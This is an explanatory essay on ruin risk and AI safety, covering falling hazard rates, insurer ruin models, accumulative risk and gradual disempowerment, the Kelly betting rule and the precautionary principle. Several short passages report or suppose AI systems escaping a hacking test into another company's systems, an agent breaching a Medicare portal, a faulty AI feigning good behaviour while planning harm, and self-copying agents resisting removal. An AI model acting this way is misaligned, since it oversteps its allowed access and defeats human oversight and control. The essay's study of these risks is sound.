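Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any real risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. This holds if the risk stays constant forever, but a society can survive indefinitely if its risk falls fast enough.

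Call the hazards in successive years h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The chance of surviving all of them is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)… Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), the product is never more than e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)). If the hazards add up to an infinite sum, the chance of surviving for ever is therefore zero. If they add up to a finite sum, and ruin is not certain in any single year, the chance stays above zero. (For any hazard up to one half, 1 − h is at least e^(−2h), which keeps the product from shrinking to nothing.)

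For example, suppose the yearly chance of ruin is 1% for the first ten years and halves every decade after that. The yearly chances add up to 10% + 5% + 2.5% + … = 20%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 82%.

A slower fall in the hazard may not be enough. A hazard of 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third and so on also starts at 1% and falls every year. But the chance of surviving n years is 99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 and so on for n terms, which cancels to 99/(99 + n). That is about 9% after 1,000 years, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

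Planners do not need to guarantee survival forever. If the annual risk of ruin settled at one in a million, its sum over all future years would be infinite and ruin would eventually be certain, but there would still be an even chance of surviving for almost 700,000 years.

If the hazard is going to fall, effort does the most good while the hazard is still high. In the 82% example, half of the total hazard comes in the first decade. Halving the hazard during that decade alone would raise the chance of surviving forever from 82% to about 86%, while halving it during the fifth decade alone would add only a quarter of a percentage point. Making the hazard halve every five years instead of every ten would raise the chance to about 90%. Lasting improvements, such as a better way to check what a model is doing, can therefore be worth more than a temporary cut.

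The argument for concentrating effort now depends heavily on the risk of ruin falling later. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, a society could expect to last about 100 years, and halving the risk for the next decade would add about five years. Five more years for everyone alive would be a very large benefit, but far smaller than the benefit of getting a civilisation safely through a dangerous period that then ends.

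Nobody knows whether the hazard from AI will fall as engineers learn to control the systems and governments learn to supervise them, or rise as models become more capable and more people can run them. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra shows that capability is rising, but the hazard also depends on safeguards. The best time for safety work is uncertain too, because research takes years and may have to start well before the hazard peaks.

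### How small losses ruin an insurer

In all these examples, a single event causes ruin. If many small harms can also add up to ruin, some of the work on everyday failures also helps prevent it, which matters a great deal for dividing safety effort. Insurers have studied a version of this problem since 1903, when the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg described how a company could fail through its ordinary business.

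*Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) sets out the classical model. An insurer starts with reserves u and earns premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random, averaging λ a year, with a mean size of μ. Ruin happens when the claims first use up the reserves and all the premiums earned so far.

The insurer charges more than it expects to pay out by a safety margin θ, so its income is c = (1 + θ)λμ. A margin of 0.1 means that income is 10% higher than average claims. With no margin, the insurer will eventually be ruined however large its reserves.

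Suppose claims follow an exponential distribution, in which very large claims are extremely rare. Only about one claim in 22,000 is more than ten times the average. The probability that the insurer is ever ruined is then

ψ(u) = exp(−θu / ((1 + θ)μ)) / (1 + θ)

The formula comes from tracking each new record low in the reserves. The chance that the reserves ever fall below their starting level is 1/(1 + θ). If they do, they first fall below it by μ on average, and the chance that they later reach a still lower level is again 1/(1 + θ). Ruin happens if these drops add up to more than u. The number of drops is random and their sizes are exponential, and calculating the probability of ruin from this gives ψ(u).

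An insurer with reserves of 20 times its mean claim has a 15% probability of ruin if its margin is 10%, and a 3% probability if its margin is 20%. It can survive forever because its reserves tend to grow, which lowers its chance of ruin in any given period.

Ruin in this model is hard to detect in advance because no single claim leading up to it looks unusual. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* explains a technique for finding the most likely way for a rare event to happen. For the insurer with a 10% margin, it shows that ruin usually follows a run of roughly 200 claims that arrive about 10% faster and are about 10% larger than normal.

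The insurer can also improve its margin by making claims smaller. If the average claim shrinks by a twelfth and income stays the same, the margin rises from 10% to 20%, and the probability of ruin falls from 15% to about 2%. A modest reduction in everyday losses therefore removes most of the risk of ruin. The same reduction would barely help an insurer with a margin of 100%, since its probability of ruin is already about one in 44,000.

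### When one claim is enough

As reserves grow, the probability of ruin falls exponentially if very large claims are rare enough, as with exponentially distributed claims, but more slowly if claims are heavy-tailed, at a rate set by the tail. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the standard formulas for both cases.

Suppose the mean claim is still 1, but the chance that a claim exceeds any size z is 1/(1 + z)². For large reserves, the probability of ruin is then roughly 1/(θ(1 + u)). An insurer with a 10% margin and reserves of 1,000 faces about a 1% chance of ruin, whereas with exponential claims the chance would be negligible. Doubling the margin only halves the heavy-tailed insurer's risk, but it cut the risk to a fifth in the earlier exponential example.

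The usual route to ruin is also different. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) describes it as a single big jump, where business goes on as normal until one claim exceeds everything the insurer has. *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema* (2025) notes that one exceptional claim may dominate total losses in catastrophe and liability insurance. An insurer facing such claims would do better to cap its largest possible payout than to slightly reduce every small one.

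For a society, the reserves might be its wealth, its skills and people's trust in its institutions. Income would be its ability to repair damage and learn, and claims would be the harms AI causes. The comparison is loose, because nobody can measure these things on a single scale. The model also assumes that claims are independent of one another and of the insurer's condition, whereas a weakened society may suffer more harm as a result.

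No one knows how large society's margin is, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and finds that current efforts to build it for AI are uneven and largely untested. Everyday AI harms will never add up to ruin if the margin is wide, but small changes in those harms could matter a great deal if it is thin.

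### Decisive and accumulative risk

The same contrast appears in the debate on existential risk from AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls a risk decisive if one abrupt, large-scale event would end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. The standard example is an unstoppable superintelligent system that pursues a goal people did not intend. The paper calls a risk accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

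Decisive risk resembles a single enormous insurance claim. With accumulative risk, small losses deplete a society's reserves until a shock it could otherwise have survived ruins it. A society with reserves of 20 can absorb a loss of 10, but not after years of minor harm have reduced those reserves to 8.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Fabricated video and text have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens closely. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread among people who no longer trust official information, and governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

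She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply is convincing about how far a collapse could spread, but less convincing about whether it would be permanent, since the world recovered from the pandemic's disruption.

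Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and a simpler model would miss it. She proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants researchers to give the build-up of social harms as much attention as the failures of superintelligent systems. But she does not say where the critical thresholds are, so the monitors would not yet know what level of harm should alarm them.

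Connections between systems can also turn small harms into large ones. Suppose 1,000 government offices each have a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If they fail independently, about ten will fail and the others can help them. If they all rely on the same AI model and fail only when it fails, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every office fails at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humanity's resilience has historically depended on its many parts failing in different ways.

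### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", a form of ruin that can happen without a collapse. According to Jedlička's summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI systems replace people at work and in economic decisions, produce much of the culture, and run more of the state. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, until the change is effectively irreversible.

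Part of the reasoning is that institutions look after people partly because they need them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and that reason weakens if most of its revenue comes from machines. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, cite Kulveit and colleagues in arguing that replacing human labour could weaken people's control as voters and consumers, as well as the influence they have simply by taking part. They conclude that AI safety should include job losses among its concerns.

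Each step may be sensible for the person who takes it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the process as a build-up of local, often rational decisions to delegate. A manager who lets software approve routine loans saves money, and so does the next manager who does the same. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, also cautions that deferring to a machine is not harmful in itself. It becomes harmful if, for example, it leaves the user with a distorted picture of reality.

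More automation is not enough to establish ruin. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it, which matches the meaning of ruin used here. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to use "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. By that definition, a prosperous but powerless humanity would not count, though its loss would be just as hard to reverse.

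Jedlička objects that in the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes matters worse and society drifts towards disaster without serious opposition. People have fought disruptive technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

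In the insurer analogy, resistance is part of the income that replenishes the reserves, so leaving it out makes ruin look more likely than it is. But the textile workers' direct effect was short-lived. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers, and gradual disempowerment is a theory about what happens when employers no longer need human workers. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while employers still depend on people's work. Jedlička also does not expect resistance to be peaceful, and argues that conflict over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

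Another reply is that AI systems that reliably did what their owners wanted would warn them of the danger and help avert it. On this view, a few people gaining most of the power is more likely than everyone losing it. Defenders of the theory answer that competition can trap even well-advised people. A company whose AI recommends keeping human staff may still dismiss them if its rivals have dismissed theirs. Neither side has evidence from a society that depends on AI nearly this much, so the probability of gradual disempowerment remains a matter of judgement.

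*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from repeated daily use get less attention than catastrophes because no single event clearly breaks a rule. A planner who funds work against ruin only when someone can name the disastrous event would miss these harms.

Not all work on everyday harm protects against ruin, though. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that short-sighted policy not only misdirects attention but also leads institutions to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people keep their votes and formal authority but no longer have real power. The paper concerns an imagined future around 2049, so it is not evidence about present budgets. Still, a government could fix thousands of visible errors while losing the ability to run its services without AI.

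Everyday work most plausibly reduces accumulative risk when it preserves the ability to notice and reverse mistakes. For example, a hospital that corrects a diagnostic program's errors helps the patients the program would have misdiagnosed. If the hospital also keeps enough doctors who can make the diagnosis themselves, it can switch the program off.

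## What does the Kelly betting rule imply?

The Kelly rule is a formula for how much of one's wealth to stake on a repeated, favourable bet. J. L. Kelly, a colleague of the information theorist Claude Shannon, published it in 1956, using the example of a gambler with private information about horse races. Investors and professional sports gamblers now use it. People also cite the rule in arguments about AI, because a society that develops a powerful technology is making a bet and has to decide how much it can withstand losing at once.

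Suppose a gambler wins with probability p. A win pays b dollars of profit for each dollar staked, and a loss costs the whole stake. If the gambler stakes a share f of their wealth every round, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds, the gambler wins close to a share p of them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of wealth grows each round by about

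g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest where a slightly larger stake would neither raise nor lower g, which happens when

pb / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly rule:

f* = p − (1 − p)/b

If f* is zero or negative, the gambler should not bet.

For an even-money bet (b = 1) with a 60% chance of winning, f* = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the gambler should stake 20% of their bankroll. The table shows what happens to $100 at different stakes.

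| Share staked each round | Average wealth after ten rounds | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | 1.5% |
| 20% | $148 | 2.0% |
| 39% | $212 | about 0 |
| 60% | $311 | −8% |
| 100% | $619 | total loss, sooner or later |

Average wealth keeps rising with the stake, and staking everything every round yields an average of about six times the starting amount after ten rounds. But a gambler who does this keeps nothing unless they win all ten rounds, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The whole average comes from that one case, in which $100 becomes $102,400.

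The rule is highly sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities and payoffs, as Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025) warn in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*. If the true chance of winning in the example were 55%, a gambler who believed it was 60% would stake twice the right amount, and their wealth would not grow. For this reason, many investors stake half of what the formula gives, which still produces about three-quarters of the growth when the estimate is right.

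### Alexander's argument about technology

In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2023) used the campaign against nuclear power as a warning to people who want to stop AI. In his account, activists in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world, but they made nuclear power so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped cause climate change. He acknowledged that the story might still have another twist.

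The blogger Scott Alexander replied about two weeks later in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He agreed about nuclear power, and thought that fear of new technology had often done more damage than the technology would have. He treated AI differently because a faulty AI system might pretend to work well while planning harm. But he recognised that opponents of every technology have some reason to call it special, so he added a more general argument from the Kelly rule.

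Alexander imagines a gambler with $1,000 and a 75% chance of winning each even-money bet. The Kelly stake is half of the gambler's money. A gambler who instead stakes everything five times ends up with about $7,600 on average, but has a 76% chance of ending up with nothing. Alexander draws a broader lesson: "even if you know a really good bet, don't bet everything at once."

Alexander then treats each new technology as a bet. Leaded petrol, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused birth defects, were all losing bets. Society mostly recovered, and he thinks it is vastly better off for having taken such bets. Building nuclear plants at full speed might have caused one or two more accidents like Chernobyl, but it would have saved tens of thousands of people a year from diseases caused by pollution. He argues that a technology that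 could destroy the world is different because pursuing it means staking everything.

Suppose a world tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of turning out well. Alexander expects a handful of people to die in accidents and everyone else to live in safety and plenty. If the world instead tries ten technologies like AI at the same odds, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone dies. He does not conclude that nobody should ever build AI. He notes that every technology, including the first vaccination, carries some tiny risk of destroying the world, and he finds the prospect of never trying AI depressing.

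This comparison depends heavily on the 50% figure. If each of the ten AI-like technologies carried a 1% chance of ruin, the world would have a 90% chance of surviving them all. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about the probability of ruin, which the Kelly rule does not provide.

A 50% chance of success also doesn't make nuclear power a good bet by itself. The Kelly stake on a 50% chance at even money is zero, so Alexander's example works only if the gains from success are larger than the losses from failure. If a win earns twice what a loss costs, the stake rises to 25% of the bankroll. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon’s Information Theory and Applications* also works through this case.

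### Many small losses instead of one large one

Applied to safety effort, Alexander's argument would favour limiting how much any single irreversible failure can destroy, while accepting more small failures.

Suppose a country can put AI in charge of any share of its economy. In a normal year, that share becomes 10% more valuable and the rest stays the same. But each year there is a 5% chance of a failure that destroys everything the AI controls. The Kelly rule gives a share of 0.95 − 0.05/0.1 = 45%. At that share, the country's wealth typically grows by 1.2% a year.

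The country can afford one safety project:

- **halving the chance of failure**, from 5% to 2.5%
- **halving the damage**, so that a failure destroys only half of what the AI controls

Either project cuts the expected loss from 5 cents to 2.5 cents a year on each dollar under AI control. A planner who looked only at expected loss would toss a coin. Under the Kelly rule, halving the chance of failure lets the country put 72.5% of its economy under AI control, with typical growth of 3.7% a year. Halving the damage lets it put the whole economy under AI control, with typical growth of 5.7%. (When a failure destroys only a share a of the stake, the formula becomes f* = p/a − (1 − p)/b.)

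The difference arises because large losses harm growth disproportionately. A country that loses a quarter of its wealth twice still has 56% of it, while one that loses half at once has 50%.

A developer could limit the damage by releasing a model to a few users first, or by giving an AI agent access to one system at a time. A government could make sure its hospitals do not all depend on the same model and that staff can still run them by hand. Wrong answers and minor breaches would continue, and a Kelly planner would tolerate them as long as each stayed small.

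The Kelly rule's tolerance of small losses is easier to justify for a gambler than for a society, because the gambler who loses a small stake also collects the later winnings. A person who loses a job because of a biased hiring program may never share in the growth that made the risk worthwhile. Someone would have to arrange compensation, which the formula doesn't include.

### Samuelson's objection

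The economist Paul Samuelson criticised the Kelly rule for decades. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) explains that he accepted the mathematics but rejected the idea that everyone should bet this way. He defended expected utility theory, in which a utility function assigns a number to each level of wealth according to how much a person values it, and the person should choose the option with the highest average utility. The Kelly rule is right for someone with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of wealth equally, but no single strategy can maximise every utility function.

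In a standard model of investment, the best stake depends heavily on the investor's utility function. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, derives the best share of wealth to put into a risky asset as (μ − r)/(γσ²), where μ is the asset's expected return, r is the return on a safe asset, σ measures how much the risky return varies, and γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. Logarithmic utility, which gives the Kelly stake, has γ = 1. An investor with γ = 2 should take half the Kelly stake, and one with γ = 0.5 should double it.

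Some people would take much larger risks than the Kelly rule allows. *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* describes an exchange in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would accept a 51% chance of creating a second, fully populated Earth if there were a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried said he would. Someone who valued worlds logarithmically would refuse unless success were certain.

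Logarithmic utility has its own awkward cases. In the same essay's example, only 1,000 people are left alive, and they can choose between a 51% chance that everyone survives, with a 49% chance that nobody does, and the certain survival of exactly 500 of them, picked at random. A planner who applied the logarithm to the number of survivors would choose the certain 500, even though the gamble gives every individual a better chance of living (51% rather than 50%). Many people may agree with the planner because humanity would carry on, but they would have to make that judgement about what matters before doing the calculation.

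Defenders of Kelly can reply without mentioning utility. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts that Samuelson's points are correct in theory, but cites a result from the economist Harry Markowitz. With probability one, an investor who follows the Kelly rule will eventually be permanently ahead of one who sticks to another fixed strategy with slower long-run growth.

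The Kelly rule's long-run advantage may take a long time to appear. Ziemba describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, with each run starting from $1,000 and each bet having an average profit of 14% on the amount staked. The median Kelly gambler finished with about $17,000, and 166 of the 1,000 finished with more than $100,000. But 130 failed to finish ahead, and the unluckiest had $18 left. Staking half as much reduced the median to about $8,000 but left the unluckiest gambler with $145. A society making a handful of decisions about AI over the next few years can't count on good and bad luck averaging out after a bad start.

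### Can the rule do without utility?

The physicist Ole Peters, whose approach is called "ergodicity economics", argues that economists can justify the logarithm without a utility function. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel copies equals its average over time in a single copy. Wealth usually isn't ergodic. In the previous section's example of 1,000 copies of a country, average wealth grew rapidly while nearly all the copies were ruined.

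In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) describe a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average result is a 5% gain per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who keeps going typically loses about 5% per toss. Peters and Gell-Mann say a planner needs to know only how gains and losses build up over time. If they multiply, the planner should maximise the growth of log wealth, which is the Kelly rule. If they add up in fixed amounts, the planner should maximise the ordinary average.

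Peters (2011) concludes in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that, by this criterion, nobody should take a gamble with any chance of bankruptcy, which would matter a great deal for AI. If he is right, the ban follows from the fact that nobody can go back in time, so a different taste for risk is no grounds for rejecting it.

Economists have answered sharply. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility needs no parallel worlds. An average is a way of comparing options, and nobody has to receive it. They also construct a case in which maximising growth looks absurd. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds:

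- **Process A** divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving them with a thousandth of a cent.
- **Process B** multiplies their wealth by ten in nearly every case, but each round has a one-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power of 200,000.

B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving the person with $10 million, but its average growth rate is lower than A's because the logarithm gives so much weight to the unlikely disaster. Anyone who chose by growth rate would accept a certain, near-total loss to avoid a tiny chance of a slightly worse one. Peters could answer that three rounds are too few for a long-run average to be meaningful, but Doctor and colleagues can build a similar case for any finite number of rounds.

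Toda complains that the theory has produced few testable predictions. He asks what the theory implies a person should do as they earn, spend and invest through youth, middle age and retirement. He says any competent graduate student could solve this problem with ordinary economics.

Some experimental evidence supports Peters. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder and colleagues had people choose between gambles. Participants' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied, and roughly linear utility when they added up, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an early version, thought the difference might arise because people find multiplied gains harder to work out and so treat them more cautiously. Under either explanation, the experiment describes how people bet, which doesn't settle how much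 risk a society should take with AI.

For decisions that could end in ruin, the limits Peters sets on his method matter more than this dispute. He says the method applies only if a player can face equivalent gambles as often as they like and will eventually recover any loss short of bankruptcy. Repeated releases of slightly better models might meet that condition, but the first system that could permanently take control from people would not, because there may be only one such event.

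### A stake that nobody can divide

Ziemba points out that a Kelly gambler who does not borrow can never go bankrupt if money is infinitely divisible, because the gambler never stakes everything. If there is a smallest coin, the gambler rounds the stake down and stops playing once only that coin is left.

When the risk is extinction, humanity must stake everything or nothing, because it cannot expose 20% of itself to a superintelligent system and keep the other 80% safe unless it can confine the system to the 20%. Rounding the Kelly stake down to zero would mean never exposing anyone to such a system.

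One reply is that AI is a series of bets rather than a single one. Developers build thousands of systems, and they can start small and go further only if the results are good. This fairly describes how engineers learned to run nuclear plants, and it fits most everyday AI failures.

The stake in a trial depends on how far a failure could spread, not on the size of the trial. When OpenAI's models escaped a hacking test in July 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, they exposed another company's computers to a risk that the test's designers had meant to confine to their own. Hugging Face could recover, but an experiment with a system that could copy itself around the world and resist removal might put everything at stake, even if the experiment used little money or computing power.

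### When every option carries some chance of ruin

Taken literally, the Kelly rule breaks down when ruin is possible, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) shows that staking everything gives an expected log wealth of minus infinity unless winning is certain. This holds even when the chance of winning is 99.9999%.

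The Kelly rule cannot help anyone choose between banning dangerous AI, regulating it strictly, and leaving it unregulated, because it forbids all three equally. Each option leaves some chance of ruin, so each has an expected log wealth of minus infinity. Even a world without advanced AI could be ruined by nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, for example.

*Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* suggests a fix in which the planner treats ruin as leaving a very small amount of value instead of none, compares the options, and lets that amount shrink towards zero. The planner then always picks the option with the lowest probability of ruin, and considers ordinary gains and losses only to break a tie.

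In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors should put survival first by minimising their chance of falling below a disaster level. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) argues that planners have to judge survival separately from performance, however much they value safety, because irreversible failure leaves the usual combined measure ill-defined.

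However, giving strict priority to preventing ruin is an extreme way to set a budget. A planner would have to spend every dollar on lowering the chance of ruin from 1% to 0.999999% before spending anything to prevent a million unfair loan decisions. Real options almost never carry exactly the same chance of ruin, so everyday harms would rarely affect the budget unless work on them also lowered that chance.

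The alternative is to give ruin a fixed value above zero. Suppose an AI project would double a society's wealth if it succeeded and ruin the society if it failed. With logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable chance of failure depends on how much value the planner pretends would be left:

| Value assumed to remain after ruin | Highest acceptable chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1% of present wealth | 13% |
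| a millionth | 4.8% |
| a trillionth | 2.4% |

The Kelly rule does not determine which row is right. Economic models that cap the loss vary even more. The highest acceptable one-off risk from AI is 0.28% in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and 36% in a version of *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* that uses the logarithm of population.

### Keeping failures local

The case for containing failures does not depend on logarithmic utility. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies a decision-maker who cares only about average total reward but can fall into a catastrophic state and never leave it. The decision-maker's best strategy involves loss aversion, with losses counting for more than equal gains. A planner who rejects the Kelly rule may therefore still have good reason to keep a reserve, since a loss that brings the society closer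 to ruin also endangers all its potential future gains.

Dividing the stake helps only if one part can fail without causing the others to fail. Suppose ten companies each run an AI system with an independent 1% chance of serious failure this year. If a failure harms only the company's own customers, spreading the work over ten companies prevents one fault from harming everyone. If any failure could spread across the world, using ten companies instead of one raises the chance of a worldwide disaster from 1% to almost 10%. Regulators who want several competing developers for resilience also need barriers between the developers' systems and the rest of the world.

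The Kelly formula gives the share of wealth to expose to a gamble, not the share of a safety budget to spend on ruinous harms. To work out the second from the first, a planner would need to know the chance of ruin, the benefits of success, and how much each extra million dollars of safety work would change either. A regulator could reasonably cite the rule as a reason not to let one AI model run every hospital in the country, but the rule wouldn't help them decide whether to spend the next million on testing hospital software or on research into loss of control.

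## When should precaution replace weighing costs and benefits?

Regulators often judge a proposed rule by cost-benefit analysis. They multiply each possible gain and loss by its probability and adopt the rule if the total gains exceed the total losses. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against a grave possible harm before anyone has established its probability. If some experts suspected that an AI system could cause a disaster, a regulator using cost-benefit analysis would first estimate the probability of the disaster and the system's benefits, while one following the precautionary principle might restrict the system on suspicion alone.

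Part of the precautionary principle's appeal comes from cases such as asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, officials disregarded the danger because nobody had proved a link with lung disease, and by the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The two best-known versions of the precautionary principle differ in strength. The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government can accept this and still weigh costs. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference called for precautionary action and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Under the Rio version, an AI developer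 could not avoid regulation by pointing out that nobody had proved its model dangerous, while the Wingspread version would require the developer to show that the model was safe.

### Local harm and systemic ruin

Taleb and colleagues want a strong principle that people rarely use. They recommend ordinary risk management, including cost-benefit analysis, for local harms from which society can recover. If an action might cause irreversible ruin throughout a system, they would forbid it unless its proponents could show with near-certainty that it was safe. They sort cases with three tests:

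- **Does the harm spread?** One pedestrian's fatal mistake does not cause others to make it, but an infection passes from person to person.
- **Is it irreversible?** A gambler who loses part of a fortune can win it back, but an extinct species is gone.
- **Is the tail heavy?** No single day could account for 99% of a year's heart attacks, but one financial crash can outweigh decades of small losses.

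Only a harm that is both systemic and heavy-tailed calls for precaution. Taleb and colleagues think rigorous risk management is enough for heavy-tailed harms that stay local.

Taleb and colleagues don't use cost-benefit analysis for ruin because they measure a harm partly by how long it lasts. Ruin is permanent, so they treat it as an infinite harm. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. A regulator would therefore need to know only whether global harm was possible, and Taleb and colleagues think scientists can often establish that from how a system's parts connect.

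The weakest step is treating ruin as infinitely costly. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls this implausible because people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things they value. An infinite cost also leaves a regulator unable to choose between options that all carry some chance of ruin, just as the Kelly rule does. A defender could drop the infinite cost and keep much of the precautionary rule, because multiplying an enormous loss by its probability gives little guidance when estimates of that probability differ by a factor of a thousand.

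### Nuclear power and modified crops

Taleb and colleagues would use ordinary risk management for small-scale nuclear power because scientists have studied its dangers closely and the harm from a local accident is far from global. They would apply the precautionary principle only if nuclear power grew large enough to have systemic effects, and they leave that threshold to further analysis.

Taleb and colleagues apply precaution to genetically modified crops from the start. Modified plants can breed with wild ones, after which nobody can separate them. Farmers also grow them over huge areas, and modified varieties made up almost 90% of American corn in 2014. Taleb and colleagues consider traditional breeding safer because a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads. Supporters say modified crops could prevent famine. Taleb and colleagues blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural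 policy, and compare the famine argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

Read and Burnham's *Risky Business* describes how the Supreme Court of the Philippines used the precautionary principle as a decisive reason to act against genetically modified crops. The court set that ruling aside in 2016, after the disputed field trials had ended.

The contrast between nuclear power and modified crops shows a gap in the tests. A modified gene could spread around the world and do no damage, so evidence that something spreads is not evidence that it would be ruinous. The tests also have trouble with antibiotics. Taleb and colleagues exempt them as long as their use stays local, but the paper's list of unforeseen medical harms includes drug-resistant bacteria, which can spread beyond the place of use. The tests are most reliable for judging whether a harm could spread, because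 engineers can examine the connections. They are less reliable for judging how far it must spread to count as systemic, because the paper gives no threshold.

### Applying the tests to AI

| | Does the harm spread? | Can society reverse it? | Is the tail heavy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased hiring tool** | Only among employers who use it | Yes | No, the number of applicants limits it |
| **Hacked portal** | Not in the Medicare breach | Yes | Not for this portal, but perhaps for such agents |
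| **Self-spreading AI agent** | Yes | Perhaps not | Probably |

A biased hiring tool belongs under ordinary risk management because society can recover from the harm it does. Officials can withdraw the tool, and courts can order compensation. If a thousand employers use the same tool, they may all turn away the same people, so there is still good reason to test it carefully and to avoid relying on a single supplier.

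The Medicare portal breach is harder to classify because it did little damage but the agent's behaviour was alarming. The damage calls only for ordinary risk management, while releasing many agents that behave this way might call for precaution. The tests do not specify whether a planner should classify the damage or the release of such agents.

A self-spreading agent, one that copies itself to new computers and finds the resources to keep running, comes closest to the paper's idea of ruin. But engineers have cleaned up after computer worms that spread worldwide, so the agent would be ruinous only if it did irreversible damage or people could not remove it. Under the rule, its developer would have to show that neither could happen. Taleb and colleagues also prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new intervention, which may have unforeseen effects. They would presumably rather keep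 such an agent off the internet than release a second AI system to find and remove it.

### Choosing the best worst case

Philosophers have tried to turn the principle into an exact rule for choosing. One candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *‘We simply do not know’*, a later article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose B, which seems sensible if you know nothing about the probabilities. But if A were almost certain to pay and B almost certain to bring the slap, A might be better.

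Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- nobody has reliable probabilities
- the people choosing care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes
- the threat is realistic

For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases would care a great deal about losing that benefit, so the conditions would not support a permanent ban. They could support a month of extra testing before a release, since little would be lost by waiting that long. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a few practices from navigation capture them better.

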